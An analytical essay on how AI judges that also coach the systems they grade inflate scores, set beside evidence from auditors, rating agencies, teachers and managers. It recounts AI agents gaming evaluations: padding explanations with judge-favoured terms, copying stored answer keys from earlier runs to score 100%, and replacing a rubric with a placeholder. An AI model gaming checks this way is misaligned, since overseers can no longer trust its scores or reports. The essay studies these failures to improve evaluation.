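
For decades, search engine developers paid assessors to judge whether a page answered a query. Language models now do much of that work. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's GPT models to assess relevance for its Bing search engine. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) adds that Microsoft retrains parts of Bing on labels generated by language models. Such models therefore help shape search results as well as grade them. Measuring the effect on the grades would require comparing them with human ratings of Bing's results before and after the retraining.

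### Search systems that contain the judge

In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz accepts that a search system improves when its builders add a language-model judge to it, for instance to reorder the pages it finds. Human raters confirm the improvement. She objects to using the same judge, or a similar one, to rank the improved systems against each other, because the ranking then increasingly rewards systems for agreeing with the judge.

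The figures behind her argument come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of contests run by NIST, the US standards agency. One contest in 2024 used UMBRELA, an open copy of Bing's relevance judge. Dietz and colleagues ranked the 60 best entries twice, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human labels. The two rankings differed on which system was better in 8% of pairs. Results like this had led some researchers to suggest that models could replace human assessors. Clarke and Dietz disputed that conclusion in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024).

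The researchers then altered every system's list by moving the documents that UMBRELA rated highest to the top. This improved the results, as measured by human labels. But UMBRELA and the human assessors now disagreed on about 320 of the 1,770 possible pairs of the 60 systems (18%), up from about 140. Twelve of the altered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 when UMBRELA graded them, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when people did.

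This simulation was an extreme case because the same labels were used to reorder the documents and then to grade them, so scores were bound to be very high. A team running its own copy of the judge would get somewhat different labels. The reordering also made the systems more alike, and small errors can easily change the ranking of similar systems, so some of the new disagreements may not be due to favouritism. The simulation reordered every system's documents, so it doesn't show whether a system that uses the judge would outrank a better one that doesn't. One real entry suggests that it could. It included a language-model judge and scored 0.81 when graded by UMBRELA but 0.63 when graded by people.

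Dietz predicts a spiral in which researchers certify a judge on existing systems, builders adopt it because it helps, and the certification no longer applies to the systems they build next. Her short position paper presents no new data, and evidence of such drift in real contests is hard to find. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on written answers from three TREC contests in 2025. The correlation between a judge's ranking of the systems and the official ranking ranged from about 0.40 to 0.69, compared with 0.84 for UMBRELA in 2024. This drop can't be attributed to drift, because the 2024 figure was for lists of documents, and the judge models and scoring rules also differed. In one of the 2025 contests, a crude formula based on keywords and length (0.53) did better than either language model (0.40 and 0.43). Detecting drift would require the same judge and the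 same task every year, with separate results for entries that contain a judge and entries that don't.

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose organisers gave teams a list of documents ranked by a language model. Human assessors scored each document by how many parts of the user's request it covered. GPT-4.1 models had drafted the list of parts, which people then reviewed and edited. A team that asked GPT-4.1 to break up the same request might get a very similar list.

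### Whether a system can copy the grader's safeguards

The usual defences against this circularity are panels of judges, hidden labels and varied prompts. In *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, Dietz argues that these defences are useless as safeguards because builders can put all of them into their own systems. She exempts only human judgment.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Crucible, a report writer that borrows methods from its grader. The grader checks whether the cited documents support each sentence and whether the report covers a list of required facts. People wrote these lists for 19 requests without help from a language model. When Crucible discarded sentences that failed the grader's citation check, its citation scores rose by 18% to 20%. When the researchers also gave it the required facts, it could reach 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure.

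The citation check was easy to copy, but the list of facts was not. The researchers had to give Crucible the list, which raised its coverage of the required facts by 44% to 59%. Crucible would have gained little from the list if it could already guess the facts. In a 2025 contest, the team's efforts to improve its guesses raised coverage only from 0.27 to 0.33. Hidden labels can still protect a grade if people write them and a model can't easily reproduce them.

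Copying a check can also improve the work. In the same 2025 contest, the citation filter raised the automatic citation score from 0.83 to 0.99. Other versions of the system scored about as high, so the score no longer distinguished them. In a different contest, where people checked the citations, the team's versions scored between 0.59 and 0.80. Only human ratings of the same reports could show how much of the rise to 0.99 reflected better citations. The researchers compared one ordinary report with one produced using both the filter and the leaked facts. They disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, but one found the second report's citations more faithful.

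Dietz's claim is too broad because it doesn't hold for exact checks such as proof checkers, which stay reliable however often a generator runs them. Copying a check makes the grade unreliable only if the check makes errors that the system can learn to exploit. Developers also copy human judgment imperfectly when they train reward models on people's preferences. They can't copy the verdicts of people they haven't asked yet, which is why Dietz wants new human ratings of the current systems in every contest.

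### A prompt that adopted the judge's vocabulary

Wahi's case of lexical camouflage, mentioned earlier, comes from software that reviews contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes how one model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt to raise its test scores. All the models, including the judges, belonged to the same family.

In the tests of company-policy compliance, each case was marked on whether the agent classified a clause correctly, whether it quoted the right passage, and whether its explanation matched a human reviewer's. Only the explanation mark came from a language-model judge. The rewritten prompt told the agent to start every explanation with a fixed preamble full of terms that this judge favoured. The preamble raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in precision. Without the separate marks based on reviewers' decisions, the change would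 have looked like a large improvement.

The size of the jump is uncertain. Wahi gives no figures for precision. The two percentages also can't both come from the same set of cases unless that set has at least 65, and none of the compliance tests had more than 19. Wahi may have pooled several tests, or counted different cases before and after the change.

In another incident, agents with access to files found the stored results of earlier runs of a 47-case contract test, copied the expected answers and scored 100%. The same agent scored 68.1% without the files, although it had also lost its tools, which may explain part of the drop. Wahi discovered the copying because one of the cases was faulty. Its answer key required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so nobody who had honestly read the contract would have passed it. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible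 cases and treats a perfect score as a warning sign.

A prompt can also get the best score by disabling the judge. In an early version of a loop meant to bring a judge's scores closer to expert ratings, the optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. On average, a constant 3 was closer to the experts' ratings than the original judge's generous scores were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software chose the placeholder as the best version, and a human audit caught the mistake.

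The best evidence of real improvement in Wahi's loops comes from 100 contract-editing cases, 19 of which the optimiser never saw. The pass rate rose by 10.5 points on those 19 and by 11.1 points on the other 81. Wahi considers this enough to show that the gain carries over to new cases, but 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged test could move the result by one case. A language model also judged both groups, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly.

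### Exam questions that passed their coach

*The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 9,074 English questions for American schools, covering 755 curriculum standards. A commercial grader, itself a language model, passed 97.8% of them. The grader's comments on earlier questions had also been used to coach Claude. The system had turned them into 44,844 correction rules, and it added up to ten relevant rules to each new prompt, along with examples of accepted and rejected questions.

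Three models from other companies then marked a sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. They used a different definition of an acceptable question. For 100 questions of each type, they accepted these percentages:

| Judge | Multiple choice | Fill in the blank |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial grader | 98 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96 | 67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 99 |

Chen and colleagues also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After they adjusted for how rarely the grader rejects a question in normal use, kappa was about 0.13. Such a low value is compatible with agreement on most questions. Suppose the grader rejects 22 of 1,000 questions, a second judge rejects 100, and both reject the same 10. They agree on 898 questions, or 89.8%. Chance alone would give 88.2%, so

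kappa = (0.898 − 0.882) ÷ (1 − 0.882) ≈ 0.13

In this example, the grader misses 90 of the 100 questions that the second judge considers faulty.

The other three judges agreed with one another no better than with the grader, so the low kappa doesn't prove that the grader was too lenient. The judges' reasons for rejecting questions are more informative. When GPT-5.1 rejected a fill-in-the-blank question that the grader had passed, it objected to an incomplete answer key in 12 of 13 cases. Gemini made the same objection in 18 of 31. If they were right, a pupil could write a good answer and lose the mark because it wasn't in the key.

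No teacher or pupil tested the questions. The outside judges didn't mark any questions from before the coaching, so their verdicts can't show whether the coaching widened the gap. The pass rate of another generator, Kimi K2.5, on fill-in-the-blank questions for the final school year rose from 68.6% to 88.5% in about a week as the rules accumulated. That gain may well be real, but only the coach measured it.

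The same team tried to train a smaller model to copy the grader, using about 40,000 verdicts. The version that caught the most failures flagged 63% of the questions the grader had failed, but the grader had failed only 15% of the questions that version flagged. A grader's exact verdicts can therefore be hard to reproduce. This offers only limited protection, because a generator can learn to satisfy a grader without being able to imitate it, as Zhou's generator did with a panel of three.

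### How makers of products separate the roles

Anthropic's grade-and-revise service keeps the writer and the checker in separate sessions, but both can be the same model. The checker that coached the drafts also gives the final verdict. The company's reported gains don't show how often the checker passes faulty work.

Valence, which sells AI coaching for employees, reports in a case study in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that language-model judges rated its product's effectiveness higher than people did when the judges scored text from their own model. The company now uses different models to write and to score, and calibrates the scorer on conversations that people have labelled. It gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much these changes reduced the inflation. Valence also describes moving towards using the scorer as a training reward and letting it intervene when the quality of a conversation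 drops. Either change would turn the grader into a coach, and the company warns of reward hacking and feedback loops.

Canva, a maker of design software, evaluates its search tool differently. A language model invents a document and then a query that a user might type to find it again, so the correct result is known before the search starts. The search system in the case study contained no language model, and Canva later tested promising changes on real users. The method suits searches with one correct result but would not work for grading an essay or a business report.

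Wahi's system divides the work among several models. One diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a third grades the draft, while a coordinating agent runs the tests and applies approved changes. Simple mechanical checks can overrule the grader's approval. If the grader rejects a draft, its comments go back to the drafter for up to three attempts. The drafter retains the earlier objections, and Wahi admits that this can lead it to satisfy the grader rather than improve the prompt.

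Over about 50 rounds, the mechanical checks and tests stopped or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. These interventions were probably worthwhile, but the count doesn't show how many harmful changes got through or how many useful ones the checks blocked.

### Alignment training and its separate audits

Companies also grade and coach models when they train them to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who saw only the test score.

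Other training carried over better to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. The model could not simply repeat what it had practised, because the test placed it in the dilemma instead of a person it was advising. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. This is good evidence that coaching can improve behaviour beyond the coached cases, although a test of fictional dilemmas can't establish how a model will act when the stakes are real.

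In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This comparison shows that the agents did more than find obvious fixes, but their methods could still suit the measurements better than the underlying problem. An audit that the agents could neither run nor learn from, like the separate audits of Claude, would test for that.

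### What 250 human checks can show

Many of the missing comparisons would be cheap to make. Suppose that teachers check a random sample of the 9,074 exam questions and accept a share p of the n questions they see. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If they accept 200 out of 250, p is 0.80 and the margin is 0.05. The true rate is then probably between 75% and 85%, so the grader's 97.8% would be about 13 to 23 points too high. At five minutes a question, the check would take about 21 hours. The margin depends very little on the total number of questions, so 250 checks would also be enough for a million questions.

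The sample has to be random and come from the finished questions, after the system has selected and revised them. A sample of complaints or of the best examples would misrepresent how common the faults are. The teachers should also judge the questions before seeing the grader's verdict. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who had seen a model's answer tended to agree with it even when it was clearly wrong.

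Teachers make mistakes too, and a larger sample doesn't remove those errors. If they wrongly reject 5% of good questions and wrongly accept 5% of bad ones, a true rate of 80% will be measured as 77%. Having two teachers mark some of the same questions would show how much they disagree. This matters here because even the model judges gave conflicting verdicts on what was acceptable.

A sample of 250 is too small for finer comparisons. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points takes about 980 checks, and reducing it to one point takes about 6,150. To measure how much the coaching improved the questions, the teachers would also have to check a sample of questions written before it. With 250 in each sample and rates near 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so they could easily miss a real gain of 5 points. They could also miss rare faults. If one question in 200 contains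 something harmful, there is a 29% chance that none of the 250 sampled questions will.

The sample can serve as an independent check on the grader only once. If the developers use the teachers' verdicts to adjust the grader, it will tend to agree with those verdicts more than with new ones, as Wahi's judge did on the 15 software directories used to tune it.

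## Field studies of auditors, rating agencies, teachers and managers

A teacher who helped write exam questions cannot check them independently. In several professions, people often judge work they helped with, and researchers have decades of records of their judgments. The records cover real companies and pupils, but nobody assigned the double role at random, so people who took advice from their judges may have differed from the rest to begin with.

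### The self-review threat and the 2002 ban

For much of the last century, the accounting firm that audited a company might also design its bookkeeping software, value its property or plan its taxes. This created a self-review threat, because the firm could end up auditing its own work. Suppose a firm values a client's factory at $50 million, and a few months later its audit team has to decide whether that figure is reasonable. If it's wrong, the team has to say that its own firm made the mistake.

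Under IESBA's international code, a firm risks auditing its own work when a service it provides to an audit client meets two conditions. The result of the service could affect the accounts or the controls behind them, and the audit team will evaluate or rely on the judgments made in providing it. A valuation meets both conditions, while advice on factory layout would usually meet neither. For most clients, the firm can respond with safeguards, such as giving the advisory work to people outside the audit team. For listed companies and other clients that matter to the wider public, the code forbids the service, however small the sums, because it considers no safeguard sufficient.

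The strict rule against auditors advising their clients makes an exception for matters that come up during the audit. An auditor may tell the client that an entry is wrong and propose the correction, as long as the client's managers still make the decisions. Applied to AI, even this strict rule would let a grader criticise a draft, but not write part of the draft and then grade it.

American regulators worried about auditors selling other services to their audit clients long before they acted. *Non-Audit Services and Financial Reporting Quality* (Koh, Rajgopal and Srinivasan, 2013) traces the concern at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) back to 1957. In 1979 Harvey Kapnick, the head of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, proposed splitting its auditing from its consulting. The proposal caused such a row among his partners that he retired within weeks. Andersen later audited Enron,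 the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after publishing false accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling nine kinds of service to the listed companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial information systems, and internal audit (a company's own continuing checks on its finances). The SEC's *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003) explains that several of these bans don't apply if the results of the service clearly won't come up in the audit. Auditors may still recommend better controls, and they may sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand. The rules also forbid paying audit partners for selling other services to their audit clients.

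The ban is meant to prevent more than self-review. According to the law firm Olshan's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), the rules are based on the idea that auditors lose their independence if they manage the client, audit their own work or act as the client's advocate. For example, an auditor who defends a client in court has taken its side, even if the firm prepared none of the figures in the accounts.

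### Fees and faulty accounts

Researchers can't see an auditor's state of mind, so they look for a link between what a client pays its auditor for other services and signs that the client's accounts are poor. One sign is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Another is when a client is in financial trouble but the auditor doesn't issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that the client may not survive.

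A subtler sign is earnings management, in which managers nudge the reported profit towards a target. Much of a company's profit consists of accruals, which are income and costs that it records before money changes hands. Researchers use a formula to predict normal accruals from figures such as sales growth and equipment, and treat the remainder as discretionary. A large remainder may mean manipulation, or just that the formula doesn't suit the company.

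Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) used fee data from 2001 in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* and found that companies paying more for non-audit services had larger discretionary accruals and more often beat a profit target by a small margin. Companies paying higher audit fees showed the opposite pattern. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between non-audit fees and auditors' willingness to issue going-concern opinions. They suggest that auditors' fear of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighs the fees.

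Both findings could be right. A bankruptcy with no warning is a public failure that invites lawsuits, while few people would notice that an auditor had let a profit figure rise by 1%. But the evidence for earnings management is fragile. Koh and colleagues report that later researchers found the pattern only in some kinds of company, such as fast-growing small and medium-sized firms, and that it was not consistent when they used the amount of the fees instead of the ratio of non-audit to total fees.

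Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, had more detailed records, which separated the fees by type of service. They compared companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not:

| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | Status after 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial information systems | None that was significant | Mostly banned |
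| Internal audit | None that was significant | Mostly banned |
| Tax | Fewer restatements | Allowed with approval |
| Unspecified other services | Some link with more restatements | Depends on the service |

The two services with the clearest self-review threat showed no significant harm. This is limited evidence in auditors' favor, because only about 5% of companies bought information systems from their auditors by the late 1990s, and a study can easily miss an effect in such a small group. The links that did appear came mainly from larger companies.

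Koh and colleagues studied a period when such work was more common. From 1978 to 1982, the SEC required companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for other services, as a percentage of the audit fee. The researchers copied the figures by hand for S&P 500 companies, which gave them 1,281 annual records. Non-audit work made up 17.5% of the average auditor's total fee, compared with 49% in 2001, but a quarter of the companies reported buying information systems from their auditors.

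Companies that bought more non-audit services were less likely to report a tiny rise in profit (less than 1% of total assets). Those that spent more on information systems also had smaller discretionary accruals, though this result was barely significant even by a lenient standard. Accounts did not get worse when the disclosures stopped, even at companies that had bought a lot of consulting, which suggests that publicity had not been keeping the auditors honest. Koh and colleagues can't rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that companies wanting good accounts also bought good accounting systems.

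### Before and after a restriction

A rule change allows a better comparison, because companies then stop buying a service for reasons that have little to do with their own accounts. In 2006 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, barred auditors from selling aggressive tax schemes to their audit clients and from doing personal tax work for those clients' senior finance staff. The tax schemes were a clear case of self-review, because the auditor told the client how to report a transaction and later audited the report.

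Lennox (2016), in *Did the PCAOB's restrictions on auditors' tax services improve audit quality?*, compared companies whose purchases of these services fell sharply with companies whose purchases hardly changed. He found no improvement in misstatements, tax-related misstatements or going-concern opinions that he could attribute to the restriction. His method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all companies at once, such as a calmer economy. For example, if the share of companies with misstated accounts fell from 10% to 7% in the first group and from 9% to 6% in the second, both groups would have improved by 3 points, so none of the improvement would be attributed to the restriction.

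Misstatements and going-concern opinions are rare and reveal only serious failures. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* (2025) therefore repeats the comparison using four measures of earnings management and 20,043 annual records from 2002 to 2009. It too reports no detectable effect, including among clients of the four largest audit firms.

Sorting companies by their total tax purchases may blur the result, however, because the effect of banning a narrow, risky service can disappear in an average that includes many harmless ones. A company that gave up routine help with its tax return would count as affected, even though nobody had considered that service dangerous. Notbohm and Valencia (2021), in *Audit quality effects of the PCAOB's 2006 tax service restrictions*, concentrated on the audits that the restrictions affected most. The abstract of an earlier conference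 version with the same title reports some evidence that the restrictions worked.

Consulting may also harm audits by distracting the firm. The University of Notre Dame's *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* (2018) describes research by Erik Beardsley, Dennis Lassila and Thomas Omer on 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013. When clients pushed audit fees down, the offices turned towards more profitable services, and more of their clients later restated their accounts. An office that puts its effort into consulting may neglect all its audits, including those of clients that bought no advice, so the restatements could have increased without any self-review. The offices may also have done less work on each audit because fees fell.

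Penalties seem to affect how auditors treat clients that also buy other services from them. In 2004 the Taiwanese authorities suspended Procomp's auditors for two years after an accounting scandal, and investors' representatives sued them. Duh, Lee and Hua (2007), in *Non-audit service and auditor independence*, estimated how much auditors changed the profits that clients had forecast. In 2003, before the scandal, clients that paid more for other services got smaller adjustments. In 2004 that link was no longer statistically significant. The study had no comparison group of auditors who hadn't heard about the sanctions, so something else that changed in 2004 could explain the result.

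The American evidence may depend on the period too. Biswas, Griffin and Lont find in *Long term trends in non‐audit fees and audit quality* that higher non-audit fees went with fewer going-concern opinions around 2002. Later trends are consistent with an improvement in audits. Researchers have had little chance to study the banned services since the Act, because auditors can no longer sell them to these clients.

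Auditor independence rules are under review again. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denies any plan to weaken them. He has heard the complaint that a large multinational can use only a few audit firms, and that the independence rules can leave it with no choice among them. In May, he had suggested that the PCAOB revise or drop its own older independence rules, which now conflict with newer ones (Bloomberg Law, *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says*, 2026).

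### Why fees are a poor measure of self-review

The size of a fee measures how much money an auditor could lose, which is a separate risk from having to review its own work. A client might pay $5 million for marketing advice that the audit team would never have to judge. Another might pay $50,000 for a valuation that determines half the value on its balance sheet, and its auditor would face far more self-review even though the fee is a hundredth of the size.

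The ratio of non-audit to total fees is also flawed because it ignores the size of the fees. A client that pays $100,000 for the audit and $100,000 for advice has a ratio of 50%, while one that pays $15 million and $5 million has a ratio of 25%, yet losing the second client would cost the auditor far more. In *Is non-audit services a suitable proxy for auditor independence*, Anandarajan, Kleinman and Palmon question whether researchers should still use non-audit fees as a proxy for independence, now that the law bars auditors from selling audit clients many of the services that caused concern.

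Measures of poor accounts, such as restatements, are also poorly suited to the question. A company restates its accounts only if somebody finds an error, and an auditor that is blind to mistakes in its own firm's work may leave them undetected. A low restatement rate can therefore mean either that the accounts are good or that nobody has found the errors. The measure still has some value because outsiders such as regulators also find errors.

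Kizirian and Sargsyan (2016), in *The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment*, studied auditors' judgment through their working papers rather than through fees or outcomes. The papers came from 78 audits by one office of a large firm between 1996 and 1999. They recorded the auditors' estimate of the risk that the client's revenue figure was wrong, which determines how much checking auditors do. Auditors estimated a lower risk when their firm had designed or installed the client's financial information system. Other kinds of consulting made no difference to the estimate, and neither kind of work changed the size of error the auditors would tolerate.

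Kizirian and Sargsyan conclude that the consulting did not bias the auditors. They argue that a good new system reduces the risk of errors, and that auditors under financial pressure would have been lenient about every kind of consulting. This is a fair argument against money as the cause, but it doesn't rule out self-review. An auditor who trusted a system too much because colleagues built it would have given the same ratings. To find out whether the trust was justified, the researchers would have needed someone to look for errors in the revenue figures afterwards, or to compare these ratings with ratings of equally good systems from other suppliers.

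### What an adviser learns about the client

Advisers learn things that help them audit. Someone who has planned a company's taxes knows where its unusual transactions are and which ones its managers would rather not discuss. Accounting researchers call this knowledge spillover. It can make an audit better even if the auditor becomes less independent, because an audit has to find errors and then report them:

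share of errors reported = share found × share of those found that the auditor reports

Suppose an outside auditor finds 60% of the errors and reports all of them. An auditor who has also advised the client finds 75% but conceals 15% of those, and so reports about 64%, which still improves the accounts slightly. But if the second auditor checks less because they trust their own firm's work, and finds only 65%, the share reported falls to about 55%. A study of fees and restatements measures only the net effect, so it could find no link even if advising changes both how many errors auditors find and how many they conceal.

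The best evidence for spillover uses an outcome that the auditor doesn't decide, such as bankruptcy. *The PCAOB's 2006 Tax Service Restrictions and Earnings Management* summarises Robinson's 2008 research on companies that went bankrupt, which found that auditors who had earned more from tax services were more likely to have issued a warning beforehand. In Australia, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors with higher non-audit fees made fewer reporting errors with going-concern warnings, even though they issued fewer of them. Counting the warnings alone would have made these auditors look lenient rather than more accurate.

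### Rating agencies and the deals they rate

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before the financial crisis of 2008, much of the agencies' growth came from rating securities that banks built out of thousands of loans. A bank would divide the income from the loans into slices, with the safest slice paid first, and wanted as much of the total as possible to get the top rating, AAA. It could propose a structure, learn what rating it would get, change the structure and try again. The agencies also released versions of their rating models, so banks could do much of this trial and error themselves.

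In December 2008, the SEC adopted a rule that bars a rating agency from rating a security if the agency has made recommendations to the issuer, underwriter or sponsor about the security's structure or assets. The agency may still explain its assessment. For example, it can tell a bank that 78% of a deal qualifies for AAA, but not which loans to replace to reach 80%. The rule still allows the bank to work that out by having several versions of the deal scored.

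SEC staff had examined the three largest agencies earlier in 2008 and found weak controls on conflicts of interest, including analysts who took part in discussions of fees. They didn't measure whether advice had raised any ratings. Later research found errors in the ratings but didn't separate the possible causes either. John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang studied 916 of these structured deals in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012). A leading agency had often allowed a larger AAA slice than its own main model supported, and the deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. The downgrades are a reasonable check on the original ratings because they reflected how the loans performed.

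Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker's *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (2018) examines a situation closer to the double role of grader and coach. In India, companies often have ratings from several agencies and buy other services from only some of them. Agencies that sold a company other services rated it higher than agencies that did not. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect strengths that other agencies had missed. Both effects grew with the amount paid. This evidence is stronger than that in most of the audit studies because it compares different agencies' ratings of the same company and checks them against defaults. However, it suggests that the bias came more from the payments than from agencies reviewing their own work, since many of the services need not have affected what the agency was rating.

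Issuers could also approach several agencies and publish only the most favourable rating. If three honest agencies make independent errors that average zero, the highest of their ratings will be too generous by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, on average. Picking the best of n drafts by score creates the same selection effect, and banning advice does not prevent it.

### Teachers who mark their own pupils

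New York's high-school students have to pass state exams, the Regents Examinations, to graduate. For many years, teachers at each student's own school marked them. Thomas Dee, Will Dobbie, Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, looked at how many students got each score. The numbers should change smoothly from one score to the next, but far too few students scored just below the pass marks of 55 and 65, and far too many scored at or just above them.

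In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers used the size of the dip and the spike to estimate, without re-marking any exams, that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the pass marks. The method can't detect a teacher who is generous to everyone, though, because that shifts the whole curve without leaving a dip.

In 2011 New York State stopped schools from re-marking papers that had fallen just short of a pass, and New York City then moved the marking away from the students' own schools. The excess of scores at the pass marks disappeared. The new markers were also teachers and used the same marking guides, so the excess most likely disappeared because markers didn't know the students and could no longer go back over a paper to add a point.

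The teachers seem to have inflated scores to help students, not for money. The manipulation was about as common before schools faced penalties for poor results, and bonus schemes for teachers didn't explain it. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but it lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10 points, perhaps because stronger students moved on without learning the basics. Teachers could hardly have known when they inflated a score whether it would help or harm the student.

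England ran a much larger, unplanned trial when the pandemic closed its schools. The government cancelled the 2020 exams and asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have got. The exam regulator adjusted these with a formula based largely on each school's past results, which lowered nearly 40% of the grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. After four days of protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades. In 2021, teachers graded students on work they had done, with no formula. The share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% in 2020 and 44% in 2021.

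Students who had missed months of school were probably not much better than those of 2019, so most of this rise looks like grade inflation. The exact amount of inflation is harder to know because England's exam boards normally keep the share of each grade fairly steady from year to year, so the 25% partly reflects policy. The share fell again after exams returned, but the regulator had planned that too.

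Honest teachers could have produced some of the increase. Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of a B in the exam and a 40% chance of a C. A teacher asked for each student's most likely grade will reasonably predict ten Bs, about four more than the exam would have given. The regulator's formula could correct that total, but it could not identify which students would have got a C. Similarly, subtracting any grader's known average error corrects the overall pass rate but can still be unfair to individual pieces of work.

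### Managers who coach and appraise

The other reason for separating grading and coaching is to protect the coaching. Herbert Meyer, Emanuel Kay and John French (1965) made this case in *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal*, after following 92 General Electric employees through their appraisals. In one yearly interview, managers discussed an employee's faults, suggested improvements and justified the pay decision.

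Most of these employees expected praise, and on average they placed their own performance around the 77th percentile, so an accurate appraisal was bound to disappoint many of them. They tended to defend themselves against criticism instead of using it, and those who received the most criticism had made less progress on their goals 10 to 12 weeks later. Employees made more progress when they and their managers turned a problem into a specific goal. The researchers recommended discussing the work often and pay separately.

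The link between criticism and poor progress is weak evidence by itself, because managers probably criticised their weakest employees most. The defensive reactions are harder to dismiss, and they fit Adams and Ferreira's model of the company board, in which people share less with an adviser who can also punish them. But Meyer and colleagues didn't test whether separating the conversations made the appraisals more accurate. The same manager still held both conversations, and a manager who has spent a year coaching someone may want to see improvement.

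F. David Schoorman's *Escalation Bias in Performance Appraisals* (1988) studied 354 clerical workers in a large public organisation. Supervisors who had helped choose an employee, and had supported the choice, later rated that employee higher than supervisors who had taken no part did. Those who had opposed the choice gave lower ratings. The supervisors were defending their own judgment, since neither fees nor a general wish to be kind can explain why the bias changed direction with their earlier opinion. This is the closest match to self-review in any of these studies.

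### Which of these causes an AI grader could share

A company that sells both the coaching and the grades has a reason to prefer a lenient rubric or a low pass mark, because customers like to see their scores rise. The language model earns no fee and has no career to protect, so money can't tempt it as it might tempt an auditor. But the company's interest can raise every grade even when the model applies its instructions faithfully, and the Indian ratings are a warning about that kind of interest. Using separate models for coaching and grading doesn't remove this incentive if the same company profits from both.

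Teachers' loyalty to their pupils also has no obvious equivalent in a model that grades each piece of work in a new session. But a grader can still behave like the New York teachers if, for example, it has learned from human marking that examiners rarely fail someone by a single point. A developer can look for the same dip and spike around the pass mark without an anchor. The check has to use first drafts, because revising everything that scores 79 until it reaches 80 will produce a spike even if the grader is perfectly fair. Withholding the pass mark from the grader would remove the most direct cause of biased scores near it.

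A model may also stick to its earlier advice when that advice is still in its context, which is one possible reading of the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues. It can do so by continuing a text in which it has already called a change an improvement, without the pride that a person might defend. A new session removes that text but not the model's tendency to favor such changes, which led to the advice. An auditing firm has a milder form of this problem when it sends a different partner trained in the same methods.

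The risk that the graded party learns to exploit the test applies fully to AI, because it depends on what information that party receives, not on the grader's motives. Banks tuned their deals to the rating agencies' models without needing favours from an analyst. A generator that receives a score for every draft can tune its drafts to the grader in the same way, even if the developer follows the rating-agency rule and removes the written advice, and it can try far more versions than a bank could.

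## Rules for outside evaluators of AI companies

Outside evaluators of AI companies can face the same self-review threat as auditors who advise their clients. An evaluator might test whether a company's monitoring software catches AI agents that misbehave, suggest an improvement, and test the software again a few months later, which would make it both coach and grader of the company's safeguards. The company might also train its models on the evaluator's tests, which would make the models' scores a poor measure of anything beyond performance on those tests.

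Several laws, standards and open letters bear on these two problems. They show what evaluators are supposed to do, not whether doing it makes their verdicts more accurate. (For financial auditors, who have had such rules for much longer, the evidence of a benefit is mixed.)

### Rules on advice

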